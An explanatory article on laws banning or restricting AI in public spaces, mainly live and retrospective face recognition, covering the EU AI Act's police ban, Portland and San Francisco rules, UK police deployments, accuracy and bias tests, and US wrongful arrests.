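# Banning AI in public spaces: proposals, law and enforcement in Europe and the United States

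## What AI does in public spaces and what a ban can prohibit

Bans on AI in public spaces are laws that forbid some use of artificial intelligence in streets, stations, shops and other places open to the public. No law in Europe or the United States forbids every such use. A ban usually forbids one function, most often face recognition, and often applies to only one kind of user. Portland, Oregon, forbids private businesses to use face recognition where they serve the public. San Francisco forbids its own city departments to use it. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, forbids police to identify passers-by live on camera, with a few exceptions. None of these three laws forbids using AI to count passengers in a station or to drive a taxi.

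The AI Act's outright prohibitions have little to do with public places as such. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight original prohibitions, and only the one on live identification by police depends on the place being open to the public. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a prohibition on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

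### The main uses

Legislators argue most about remote biometric identification, which means finding out who people are by comparing their bodily features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. In live identification, the comparison happens as people pass the camera. London's Metropolitan Police scan shopping streets this way, and the force credits the technology with helping it arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The cameras used to be mounted on vans. Computer Weekly reported that the force plans to have them on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

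Retrospective identification is the same comparison, run later on stored material. Every police force in England and Wales does it, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Officers collect footage from CCTV, doorbells, dashcams or phones and compare it with custody photographs.

The same equipment can often do both live and retrospective identification, so the distinction depends on the delay between recording people and identifying them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Screening everyone who enters a concert is live identification, while searching the footage afterwards for the person who started a fight is retrospective. A less clear case is an officer who secretly photographs someone and searches a database on the spot,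 which the Commission says only may count as live.

Software can recognise people by voice or gait as well as by face, and the AI Act's definition includes all three. Portland's rule covers only faces, so it would seem not to apply to a shop there that recognised customers by their gait.

Other systems draw conclusions about people without identifying them. Emotion recognition infers a person's state of mind from their face, voice or movements. The AI Act bans it in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and leaves it legal in most other places. A concert organiser may, for example, use cameras to detect that the mood in one part of the audience is turning aggressive, and send guards there. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of worked examples, classes that as a high-risk system, so the Act permits it, subject to duties such as risk management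 and human oversight. Those duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the revised timetable set out by the law firm Arthur Cox.

Biometric categorisation sorts people by traits. The AI Act forbids using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on that list, so an advertising screen that chooses adverts by a viewer's apparent age does not breach the ban.

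Behaviour-detecting cameras can flag events such as a fall, a crowd surge or an abandoned bag without identifying anyone. The Commission treats some simpler systems, such as thermal cameras that count train passengers or spot trespassers on the tracks, as outside the high-risk biometric category because they detect only that a person is there. But it counts police body camera software that flags an "aggressive posture" as emotion recognition, even though it resembles behaviour detection, because the software infers anger from how someone stands and moves. Police who follow a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by the colour of his clothes and the outline of his body are not using biometric data, but they may be carrying out biometric identification if they follow him by his face or gait.

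Number-plate readers photograph vehicles and look up the plates. This identifies a car and, through the registration record, its keeper, and can reveal a good deal about where a person goes. But a plate is not a bodily feature, so a law based on biometric data will not cover it.

Smart glasses let private individuals film with a camera worn on the face. The glasses might only film, while software on a phone or a remote server recognises faces, so a ban on face recognition restricts what the wearer does with the images but not the filming. Delivery robots and driverless vehicles need cameras and other sensors to avoid hitting people, but they do not need to identify them, so keeping these machines off the pavement or the road requires a rule about their presence rather than a ban on identification.

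### How face recognition works

Police begin live identification by choosing a watchlist, the set of faces that the system will search for. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on part of the railway, gives the usual size as several hundred to a few thousand people. The software turns each photograph on the list into a template, a string of numbers representing the face's features. One company's algorithm cannot use templates made by another's, so a force that changes its software has to make them again from the original photographs.

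The camera then films a stretch of pavement or concourse, and the software searches each frame for faces. It can use only faces that are large, sharp and well lit enough. A typical two-megapixel camera can handle three or four people side by side, so police look for spots where a crowd narrows. The software makes a template of each usable face, compares it with every template on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score.

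The system reports a match only when the score exceeds a set value, called the match threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a passer-by scores 0.63 against the photograph of a wanted man. The system raises an alert if the threshold is 0.60 but not if it is 0.65, whether or not the passer-by is the wanted man. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alerts but causes the system to miss more wanted people. The police choose the threshold, within the range the software allows, and the error rates they publish apply only to the threshold used to measure them.

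When the system raises an alert, a trained operator or officer compares the two pictures and decides whether they show the same person and whether to approach. British Transport Police forbid any action based on an alert alone. If an officer stops the person, their conversation usually establishes whether the match was correct.

In a retrospective search, the system returns a list of the most similar photographs, and a trained operator picks a match or rejects them all. An investigator then makes further checks.

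Live facial recognition cannot find one wanted face without measuring the faces of everyone else who passes, and this matters for nearly every argument about banning it. British police immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match, which shortens the intrusion but does not reduce the number of people scanned.

### Identification and verification

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. A passport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, and a phone compares its user's face with the one stored on it. Identification instead compares one face with many, and the person may not know that it is happening. The AI Act leaves verification out of its ban on the ground that it is likely to have a minor effect on people's rights compared with systems that can process large numbers of people without their involvement.

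Many systems fit neither description well. For example, a gate that uses facial recognition to admit registered members searches a database, so technically it identifies them. EU rules still treat it like verification because the members signed up and knowingly approach the camera.

Stadium gates that screen for banned fans are harder to classify. The Commission's *Biometrics* page excludes such gates from remote identification because visitors must step in front of the camera to enter. Yet the Commission's 2025 guidelines give a system that screens all incoming visitors to a concert venue as an example of live remote identification. These positions are difficult to reconcile, since a banned fan at a turnstile is hardly volunteering for a search, and the other people in the queue have no more choice than a concert audience. The difference seems to be the camera's position. For a system to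 fall outside remote identification, the guidelines require people to step "actively and consciously" in front of a camera placed to invite them to do so, and knowing that cameras are present is not enough. If so, a venue could change its legal position by moving a camera from the ceiling to the turnstile.

The City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* makes exceptions for people unlocking their own or their employer's devices by face, for legal obligations, and for automatic face detection in social media apps, but not for consent. A stadium that admitted registered fans by face would therefore appear to break Portland's rule, while the same gate in Europe would fall outside the AI Act's ban.

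### When a private place is public

Stations, malls and stadiums often belong to companies, so a ban limited to public property would miss much of the filming that people object to. The AI Act avoids this by using the term "publicly accessible space", which covers any physical place, publicly or privately owned, that is open to an undetermined number of people. A place still qualifies if it charges for tickets or sets a minimum age. The term includes shops, banks, gyms, cinemas, buses, streets and parks. It excludes staff-only offices, factories, prisons, border control and anything online. An airport's common areas are publicly accessible but its passport hall is not, and a park inside a gated estate can be publicly accessible during its opening hours but not at night.

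Portland based its ban on an older term in American law, "public accommodation", which covers any place or service that offers goods, lodging, amusement, transport or the like to the public. Private homes and genuine private clubs are exempt.

A ban can cover a public place without binding everyone who uses AI there. If police install live face recognition in a shopping mall to find wanted people, they fall under the AI Act's ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not apply if the mall's owner scans the same shoppers on its own account to look for known thieves. The rules for high-risk systems and data protection law still apply to the owner. Portland's chapter does nearly the reverse, binding the mall but not the government.

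### Where a ban can bite

A legislature can intervene at several points between the development of an AI system and an arrest, and the point it chooses determines who must comply with the law.

The earliest point at which a ban can apply is the sale of a tool. The AI Act prohibits both marketing and using AI tools that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV footage, so a supplier can break the law before any customer uses the tool. Banning sales leaves regulators with fewer companies to monitor than if they had to monitor users. But it also stops people with a lawful purpose from buying the tool, which makes it a poor fit for ordinary face recognition software.

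A ban on buying AI is well suited to governments because outsiders can inspect their budgets and contracts. San Francisco prohibits its departments from obtaining face recognition. Because ordinary phones and software now include it, the city had to add an exception for products from which a department cannot delete the function, as long as the department does not use it.

Most bans on AI in public spaces apply to its use. The AI Act's rule on live identification binds the police and anyone acting for them, but a company that sells them the system does not breach it. Portland's rule binds private entities, which it defines to include individuals as well as companies. A use ban is the most precise kind because it can single out one purpose in one type of place. However, it leaves the cameras up, so someone has to find out what the software behind them is doing.

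Regulators can also act against the way a system handles data. Italy's data protection authority suspended a system at Milan's Linate airport that let passengers board by showing their faces. Garante Privacy (2026) reported that the system kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive without giving them adequate control over it, which breached the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The legal duty falls on whoever holds the data. The authority therefore did not need a ban on remote identification to stop the system, and such a ban might well not have covered a boarding gate.

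Finally, a law can limit how police rely on a match. Even where a European country allows live identification, police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, solely on the system's output. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that two competent people must separately confirm the match first. These rules protect people whom the system wrongly identifies, but not the thousands of others it scans.

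### Permanent bans, moratoriums and permits

Bans also differ in how long they last. Portland's has no expiry date, but it seems provisional because its statement of purpose describes the safeguards as lasting until "better infrastructure and policies are in place".

A moratorium lasts until a set date or until lawmakers adopt rules. Italy has one on face recognition in public places. EPIC, an American privacy group, reported in *Italy Institutes Partial Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2022) that it would run at least until the end of 2023, with an exception for judicial investigations and for preventing and punishing crime. Parliament has since extended it to 31 December 2027, according to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a network that campaigned for the extension. A moratorium can last for years, but its supporters have to win another vote at each deadline, whereas a permanent ban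 stays in force unless its opponents find a majority to repeal it.

A permit requirement allows a use once someone has approved it. IrpiMedia reported that Italy's government gave final approval on 4 August 2026 to a decree on police face recognition. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the decree requires a public prosecutor to authorise live identification, for at most fifteen days, renewable for fifteen more. The prosecutor must specify the area and the people sought.

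How much a permit requirement limits surveillance depends largely on who grants the permit and when. San Francisco's departments must get the elected Board of Supervisors to approve a written policy before they acquire other kinds of surveillance technology, but since 2024 the city's police have been allowed to use a new tool for up to a year before submitting the policy. British Transport Police require written authority from one of their own officers for each deployment of live face recognition.

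## The case for a ban and the case for regulation instead

Opponents of face recognition in public argue that the software makes mistakes, more often about some groups than others, and that police stop or jail innocent people as a result. They also argue that cameras that can identify anyone on the street would be oppressive even if they made no mistakes. Supporters answer that the cameras help police catch wanted people, and that rules can deal with the errors.

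### Errors and bias

The best-known evidence of bias is a December 2019 study by NIST, the American standards agency, of how accurately algorithms recognised the faces of people of different sex, age and race. Most algorithms performed differently from one group to another. In one-to-one matching, which is used for verification, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026).

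The industry cites the same study in reply. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that identification software from six suppliers, including one that supplies the FBI, showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. If so, bias is a fault of particular products, and buyers can avoid it. Software has also improved a great deal since then. Patrick Grother of NIST, presenting results that run to 2026, described the gains as broad and durable but warned that organisations might keep using old algorithms. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025, still reports errors by age, sex and race, but it covers one-to-one matching, so it is a poor guide to how accurately a camera can search a crowd.

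Facial recognition software used by British police has also shown racial bias. For retrospective identification, police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The government commissioned a test of the search software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, partly to understand this bias, according to the Home Office's *Summary* of the test. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the rates of false positives, meaning searches that return a match for someone who is not in the database, as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

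Police had known about bias in their facial recognition technology for more than a year before the Home Office admitted it in December 2025, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had successfully argued against a setting that reduced the bias, because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias. This weakens the case that testing is enough of a safeguard, since the police had a remedy and gave it up.

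The newest British test of live identification is somewhat more reassuring. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The crowds included 401 extras and police cadets, most of whom walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software, which Essex Police use, with a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs plus one photograph of each participant. At a match threshold of 55, which some forces have used on the street, the software recognised participants on 89% of their walks.

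To measure false alerts, the laboratory removed the participants' photographs from the watchlist and ran the video again, so that any match to a participant was wrong. This produced seven false alerts, involving three people. False alerts fall roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, because a shorter list has fewer photographs that happen to resemble a passer-by. The laboratory therefore expects about 1 false alert per 5,700 passers-by with 18,000 photographs on the list, and 1 per 57,000 with 1,800.

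The laboratory classed the software as equitable at that threshold because the differences between groups could have been due to chance. But its report acknowledges that seven false alerts are too few to reveal a difference. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the differences became statistically significant. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the laboratory's figures imply a false alert for about 1 Black woman in 375, compared with 1 in 1,900 for all participants. White participants had none. The estimate for Black women is rough because only 60 took part. Still, Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) claims that no study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is true only at the higher thresholds.

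These results support regulation more than a ban, because police can largely control the number of false alerts by choosing the threshold. At a threshold of 63 there were no false alerts, although the software recognised participants on only 83% of their walks.

The system performed less well in an earlier field test, in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans with live cameras in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, though it very rarely picked out the wrong person. Part of the gap may be because participants in the laboratory's video walked in bright sun, were told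 not to look down at their phones, and had watchlist photographs taken the same day.

The Cambridge study also found that the system recognised Black participants significantly more often than others. This is unfair even when every alert is correct, because the camera is more likely to pick out a Black person than an equally wanted person of another ethnicity. Essex Police paused their deployments after receiving the study and resumed them in April 2026.

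### How many alerts are right

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system finds 8. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 passers-by, it will produce about 10 false alerts, so 8 of about 18 alerts, or 44%, will be correct. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false alerts, and only 7% of all alerts will be correct. At either rate, at least 99.9% of people who aren't on the watchlist pass without triggering an alert, but most alerts are wrong because so few of the people passing are on the list.

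Official guidance allows something close to the worse of the two cases. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 for most operations. A force could just meet that standard even if more than nine in ten of its alerts were wrong.

In practice, police forces publish much better figures. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a year's arrests in London, and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* covers six months in Croydon, south London. The Manchester figures are totals for five city-centre deployments in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). The Essex figures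 come from a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The figures for a trial at London railway stations come from Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces scanned per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3,100 |
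| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Essex, after resuming in April 2026 | 353,000 | 0 | 57 | about 6,200 |
| Manchester city centre, December 2025 and January 2026 | 114,484 | 0 | 14 | about 8,200 |
| London railway stations, six-month trial | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | no arrests |

The Metropolitan Police's false alert rate is about 1 in 300,000. At that rate, the example above would produce one false alert for every three such crowds, and about 96% of alerts would be correct. Manchester's crowds also contained more wanted people than the example assumes. The five deployments, each using a watchlist of roughly 9,000 faces, produced 55 alerts. Police confirmed 52 as correct and listed the other three as true but unconfirmed.

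The trial at railway stations produced only one alert, and it was false, according to *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a Guardian report. Even so, the trial's false alert rate was lower than the Metropolitan Police's. A false alert rate means little without knowing how many people on the watchlist are likely to pass the cameras.

Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the Metropolitan Police did not release the full Croydon evaluation when it published the headline results. Measuring how many wanted people walk past unrecognised requires a test with known participants, such as the one in Chelmsford, because a force's own records cannot show how many it missed.

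The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Biased software could cause such a pattern, but so could a watchlist with many Black people on it. None of the false alerts led to an arrest.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted fourteen people whom American police wrongfully arrested after false face recognition matches between February 2019 and August 2025. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, published in April 2026, names all fourteen, most of whom are Black. A month earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the number at "at least nine".

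The fourteenth known case is that of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Someone had made fraudulent withdrawals from banks in Maryland, and a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the photographs by eye and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. They did not check whether Williams, who had never been to Maryland, could have been there. She spent six months in jail. The ACLU has sent complaints to three Maryland police departments on her behalf.

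The ACLU also sued on behalf of Robert Dillon on 10 June 2026. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. According to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, they ran a grainy image through face recognition software, which suggested Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that a restaurant employee then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and that police used this identification and the software match to get a warrant. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* mentions a newer case, in which a North Carolina man spent three months in jail after a false match by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

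The line-up in Dillon's case shows why asking for more evidence may not help. Face recognition picks out people who look like the suspect. If police put such a lookalike in a line-up with people who resemble the suspect less, the witness will naturally choose the lookalike. Such line-ups contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) argues that officers who follow the usual warning to investigate further can therefore make the original error worse.

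The fourteen known wrongful arrests are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many face recognition searches American police run. New York's police alone ran more than 22,000 between 2016 and 2019. The true number is also probably higher than fourteen, since a defendant who never learns that police used face recognition cannot complain about it.

Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, and Dillon both came under suspicion through stored images, so a ban only on live identification would not have helped them. A narrower rule on arrest warrants might have helped. Under a settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has put a similar rule into state law. Such a rule would apparently have prevented the warrant for Dillon, if police had no more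 evidence than the ACLU describes.

### Chilling effects

More accurate software would answer the objection about errors but strengthen the objection to surveillance itself, because a camera that made no mistakes could identify everyone at a demonstration. People who expect to be identified may stay at home, which lawyers call a chilling effect. When Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, used face recognition to turn lawyers away at the door, critics objected to whom the arena chose to identify, not to the software's accuracy.

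Most of the evidence that surveillance changes behaviour comes from other settings. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when the public learned of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The study's strength is that it measured behaviour rather than survey answers, but other changes at the time may have contributed to the fall, and reading an article at home is very different from joining a march.

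The evidence on face recognition itself comes mainly from opinion polls. In *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*, Jaffer reports a poll of Londoners in which 72% wanted the public to have a say in how it is used and about two-thirds worried about errors. That shows unease, but not that anyone has stayed away from a protest. A good test would compare turnout at similar events with and without the cameras, but it would be hard to run because organisers and police both respond to what they expect of a crowd.

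When critics object that facial recognition cameras deter people from going about their lives, police point out that data on anyone who does not match is deleted immediately. This limits the harm if passers-by believe it, but they cannot see who is on the watchlist, and some agencies have looked for protesters. Biometric Update, citing Wired, reports that people have used the system in the Dillon case to try to identify peaceful demonstrators and that nobody audits it for misuse. Even without proof of deterrence, critics can argue that people are entitled to walk through a city unidentified.

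### Arrests and crime

Arrests are the clearest evidence of the benefits. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests through live identification in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. Of the roughly 1,400 people it had arrested this way by then, more than 1,000 had been charged or cautioned, so the stops were mostly not trivial. Essex Police report over 120 arrests between August 2024 and May 2026, and say they also found several missing or at-risk people, but don't give a number.

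Arrest totals cannot show how many of these people the police would have found anyway, or what the same officers could have achieved by knocking on doors. That would require a comparison, for example by randomly assigning some wanted people to a watchlist and searching for the others by ordinary means. None of the published British results includes such a comparison.

The evidence on crime rates is weaker still. The Metropolitan Police report that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and offences against women and girls by 21%. But crime might have fallen without the cameras, and the published summary does not compare Croydon with similar areas that had none.

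One of the Cambridge studies in Essex did look at whether deployments affected crime and found no noticeable impact during or after them, according to Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against live facial recognition. This undercuts the broader claim that the cameras deter crime. It is still consistent with the arrest figures, because a van that visits a high street for a few hours can catch a wanted person without making the street safer the following week.

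The rail trial cost more than £320,000 and led to no arrests. British Transport Police told Jaffer they had deliberately set a high bar for the offences that could put someone on the watchlist. Limiting the technology to serious crime makes the intrusion easier to justify, but it also means scanning more innocent people for each arrest.

### Bans, moratoriums, warrants and safeguards

The strictest position is a full ban, which Ban the Scan's *Your face is not a serial number* sets out for a coalition of 27 organisations in New York, including the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Legal Aid Society. The coalition backs state bills against face recognition by police, landlords, schools and businesses open to the public. Big Brother Watch opposes police use of live identification in Britain, and European groups campaigned for a ban while the EU was drafting the AI Act. Their best argument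 against regulating instead is that existing safeguards have failed, as when American officers ignored warnings and British forces had a setting reversed. But a full ban would give up the arrests made with the technology, including those for rape and domestic abuse.

Others want a moratorium. Five Democratic members of Congress, including Representative Rashida Tlaib and Senator Edward Markey, reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026. Mills reports that it would bar federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and withhold federal grants from states and local governments without a matching ban. A moratorium makes most sense to people who worry about errors or missing legislation, because engineers and lawmakers can fix those, while people who object to any identification in public have no reason to want it lifted.

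A warrant requirement would leave the decision to a judge. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, proposed one in 2019 for federal agents who use face recognition to follow a person in public for more than three days. A warrant suits the tracking of one named suspect better than live identification, because a judge can approve the search for the people on a watchlist but has no grounds for suspecting the thousands of others whose faces the camera will also measure. Judicial approval also protects people only if police must disclose how they found the suspect. Police had warrants for both Williams and Dillon, and in Williams's case the court did not know that the evidence had started with face recognition.

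Police forces generally favour use with safeguards. After the Metropolitan Police won a court case over its live facial recognition policy, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the technology one of the biggest breakthroughs for policing, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Some critics also propose safeguards. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, proposed some in place of a full ban, Computer Weekly reported. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, calls for legally binding corroboration rules, public audits of demographic bias and the exclusion of evidence that police obtained through undisclosed face recognition. These rules would be much stronger than most existing police policies, because a force that broke them could lose its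 case in court.

### Whether limited use always expands

Campaigners for a full ban often argue that safeguards only delay the spread of the technology, because any limited use will grow. Recent British experience gives this argument considerable support. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live identification, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. In January the home secretary had announced a fivefold increase in camera vans, to 50. The Croydon pilot led to the plan for fixed cameras across the West End, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* adds that the force will work with local councils to find further areas. The London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* describes a test of devices that let officers walk up to people and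 scan their faces.

The rail trial is the most telling case because good results cannot explain its growth. Despite the lack of arrests, British Transport Police announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that it was extending the trial. A trial is a poor test if the force expands it regardless of the results.

Face recognition does not always spread once a trial begins. Police in Leicestershire began trying retrospective identification in 2015 and had not used live identification more than ten years later, Biometric Update found. Essex police stopped using live identification for months after a study they had commissioned found a problem, then resumed. In the United States, regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years after false matches led staff to confront innocent customers,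 and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use. Expansion seems most likely where, as in Britain, a police force can start a trial, judge its results and extend it without outside approval.

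## The EU ban on live biometric identification by police

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to find certain victims and missing people, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects of serious crimes listed in the Act. Police can use these exceptions only where national law allows it, so unlike British forces, they cannot try out live face recognition on their own authority.

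### How the ban took shape

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already limited the ban to live identification for law enforcement. In *AI Act proposal*, a slide presentation to national governments, the Commission official Gross (2021) described the Act's prohibitions as deliberately narrow, to keep them proportionate and avoid hindering innovation. He said the ban would not cover, for example, a police search of recorded footage for offenders after the G20 summit in Hamburg, or the Danish football club Brøndby's use of live face recognition to pick out banned fans before they reach the stadium entrance. Both uses remain outside the ban in the final Act.

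In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a much broader ban, which would stop anyone from using AI to recognise people in public places, whether by face, gait, voice or other signals. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil liberties groups, campaigned for a similar ban. It tried to collect the million signatures EU citizens need to formally ask the Commission to propose a law, but fell far short.

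The European Parliament adopted much of this programme. In June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that banned live identification in public places by anyone, without exceptions. The text would have let police identify people retrospectively only to prosecute serious crimes and with a judge's approval. National governments wanted to keep live identification for emergencies and serious crime. In December 2023 the two sides reached a compromise that again limited the ban to law enforcement and restored the exceptions.

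Parliament got tighter exceptions than the Commission had proposed. The Commission's draft would have let police look for suspects in any crime on the European Arrest Warrant's list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final Act has a shorter list and requires a maximum of at least four years. Parliament also secured bans on untargeted face scraping, on sorting people by sensitive traits and on emotion recognition at work and in education. The draft banned none of these and only required users of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation to tell people about it.

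### What the ban covers

The ban, whose wording is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, applies only when a system identifies people remotely and live, in a publicly accessible place, for law enforcement.

The Commission explained each element in guidelines that it published as an approved draft two days after the ban took effect. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) states that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Bundesnetzagentur dates the versions in all EU languages to 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* points out that the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority to interpret the ban.

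A system with no database to compare people with falls outside the ban, because identification requires one. Whether identification is remote depends more on whether people actively take part than on how far away they are. An officer's body camera with facial recognition identifies people remotely when it films a demonstration indiscriminately, even if some demonstrators are a metre away. The Commission gives the contrasting example of a nuclear plant where people present themselves to an obvious camera to be let in. If the system refuses someone, it checks their face against a watchlist of terrorists. The Commission does not count this check as remote, because the person chose to step up to the camera.

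A system still counts as live if police add a short pause, because the Act's preamble rules out using minor delays to evade the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that whether a search is live depends on the facts of each case, so there is no fixed number of minutes after which it stops being live.

The Commission's rule of thumb is that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. This works well for a concert, where the audience stays for hours, but badly for a pavement, which people may leave within a minute. Read literally, the rule would let police hold street video for five minutes, search it and radio the results to officers round the corner. The Commission can hardly have intended this, since its guidelines also describe live systems as ones that help users react quickly and track people's movements. A court would probably treat such a search as live,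 but police could cite the rule of thumb to argue that it isn't.

A street leading to a border crossing normally counts as a publicly accessible space, but the crossing itself does not. The ban also does not cover police use of live identification in someone's home.

Law enforcement means preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes, carrying out sentences, and guarding against threats to public security. The ban also covers a company acting on behalf of the police, but only if the police supervise it and instruct it on all major aspects of the task. For example, it covers a transport company that secures its stations under police instructions, but not a bank that looks for fraudsters to protect itself.

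The ban covers only law enforcement. In some countries, searching for a vulnerable missing person is an administrative task if nobody suspects a crime, so the GDPR governs the search instead. The AI Act also excludes national security, so an intelligence service could scan a station for foreign agents without breaching the Act. If officers stop someone who cannot or will not say who they are, they may look the person up in a database without the prior authorisation that the Act requires for live identification. The Act's preamble treats this as an ordinary identity check because the person is present.

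### Five cases

Five common uses of cameras show how much depends on a single missing element.

| Case | Missing element | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A police van scans a street against a watchlist | None | Banned unless an exception applies |
| Police search the same footage the next day | Live operation | Not banned; high-risk |
| A supermarket runs its own watchlist | Law enforcement purpose | Not banned; high-risk |
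| A passport gate checks a traveller | Remote identification and a publicly accessible space | Not banned |
| A camera spots an abandoned bag | Identification | Not banned |

In one example from the European Commission's guidelines, police park a van with face recognition cameras outside a football stadium during a European Championship match. Their watchlist mixes suspects in serious crimes with suspected burglars and fraudsters, people of interest to intelligence officers, and vulnerable people with mental health problems. The police have no reason to think that any particular person on the list will attend. The Commission considers this unlawful, even though police could probably have justified looking for some of those people individually. In another example, it rules out scanning festival crowds in the general hope of finding wanted criminals. The Metropolitan Police's similar deployments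 on London shopping streets would therefore almost certainly be illegal in an EU country.

The ban does not apply if the police record the same street and search the footage the next day, even with the same software and watchlist. They can still learn who was there, though too late to stop a wanted person on the spot.

The ban does not apply to a supermarket that uses live face recognition to protect its own stock, but data protection law is a much bigger obstacle. If the police entrusted a shopping centre with finding shoplifters by live face recognition, the ban would apply, and shoplifting is not serious enough to qualify for an exception. A shop that phones the police after a match still seems to be acting for itself. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the police supply the photographs but leave the shop to run the system, because under the guidelines a shop acts for the police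 only if they instruct it on all major aspects.

The passport gate falls outside the ban both because it only verifies identity and because it stands in a border control area. Neither reason would apply if an airport let police install face recognition cameras on the ceiling of its departure hall.

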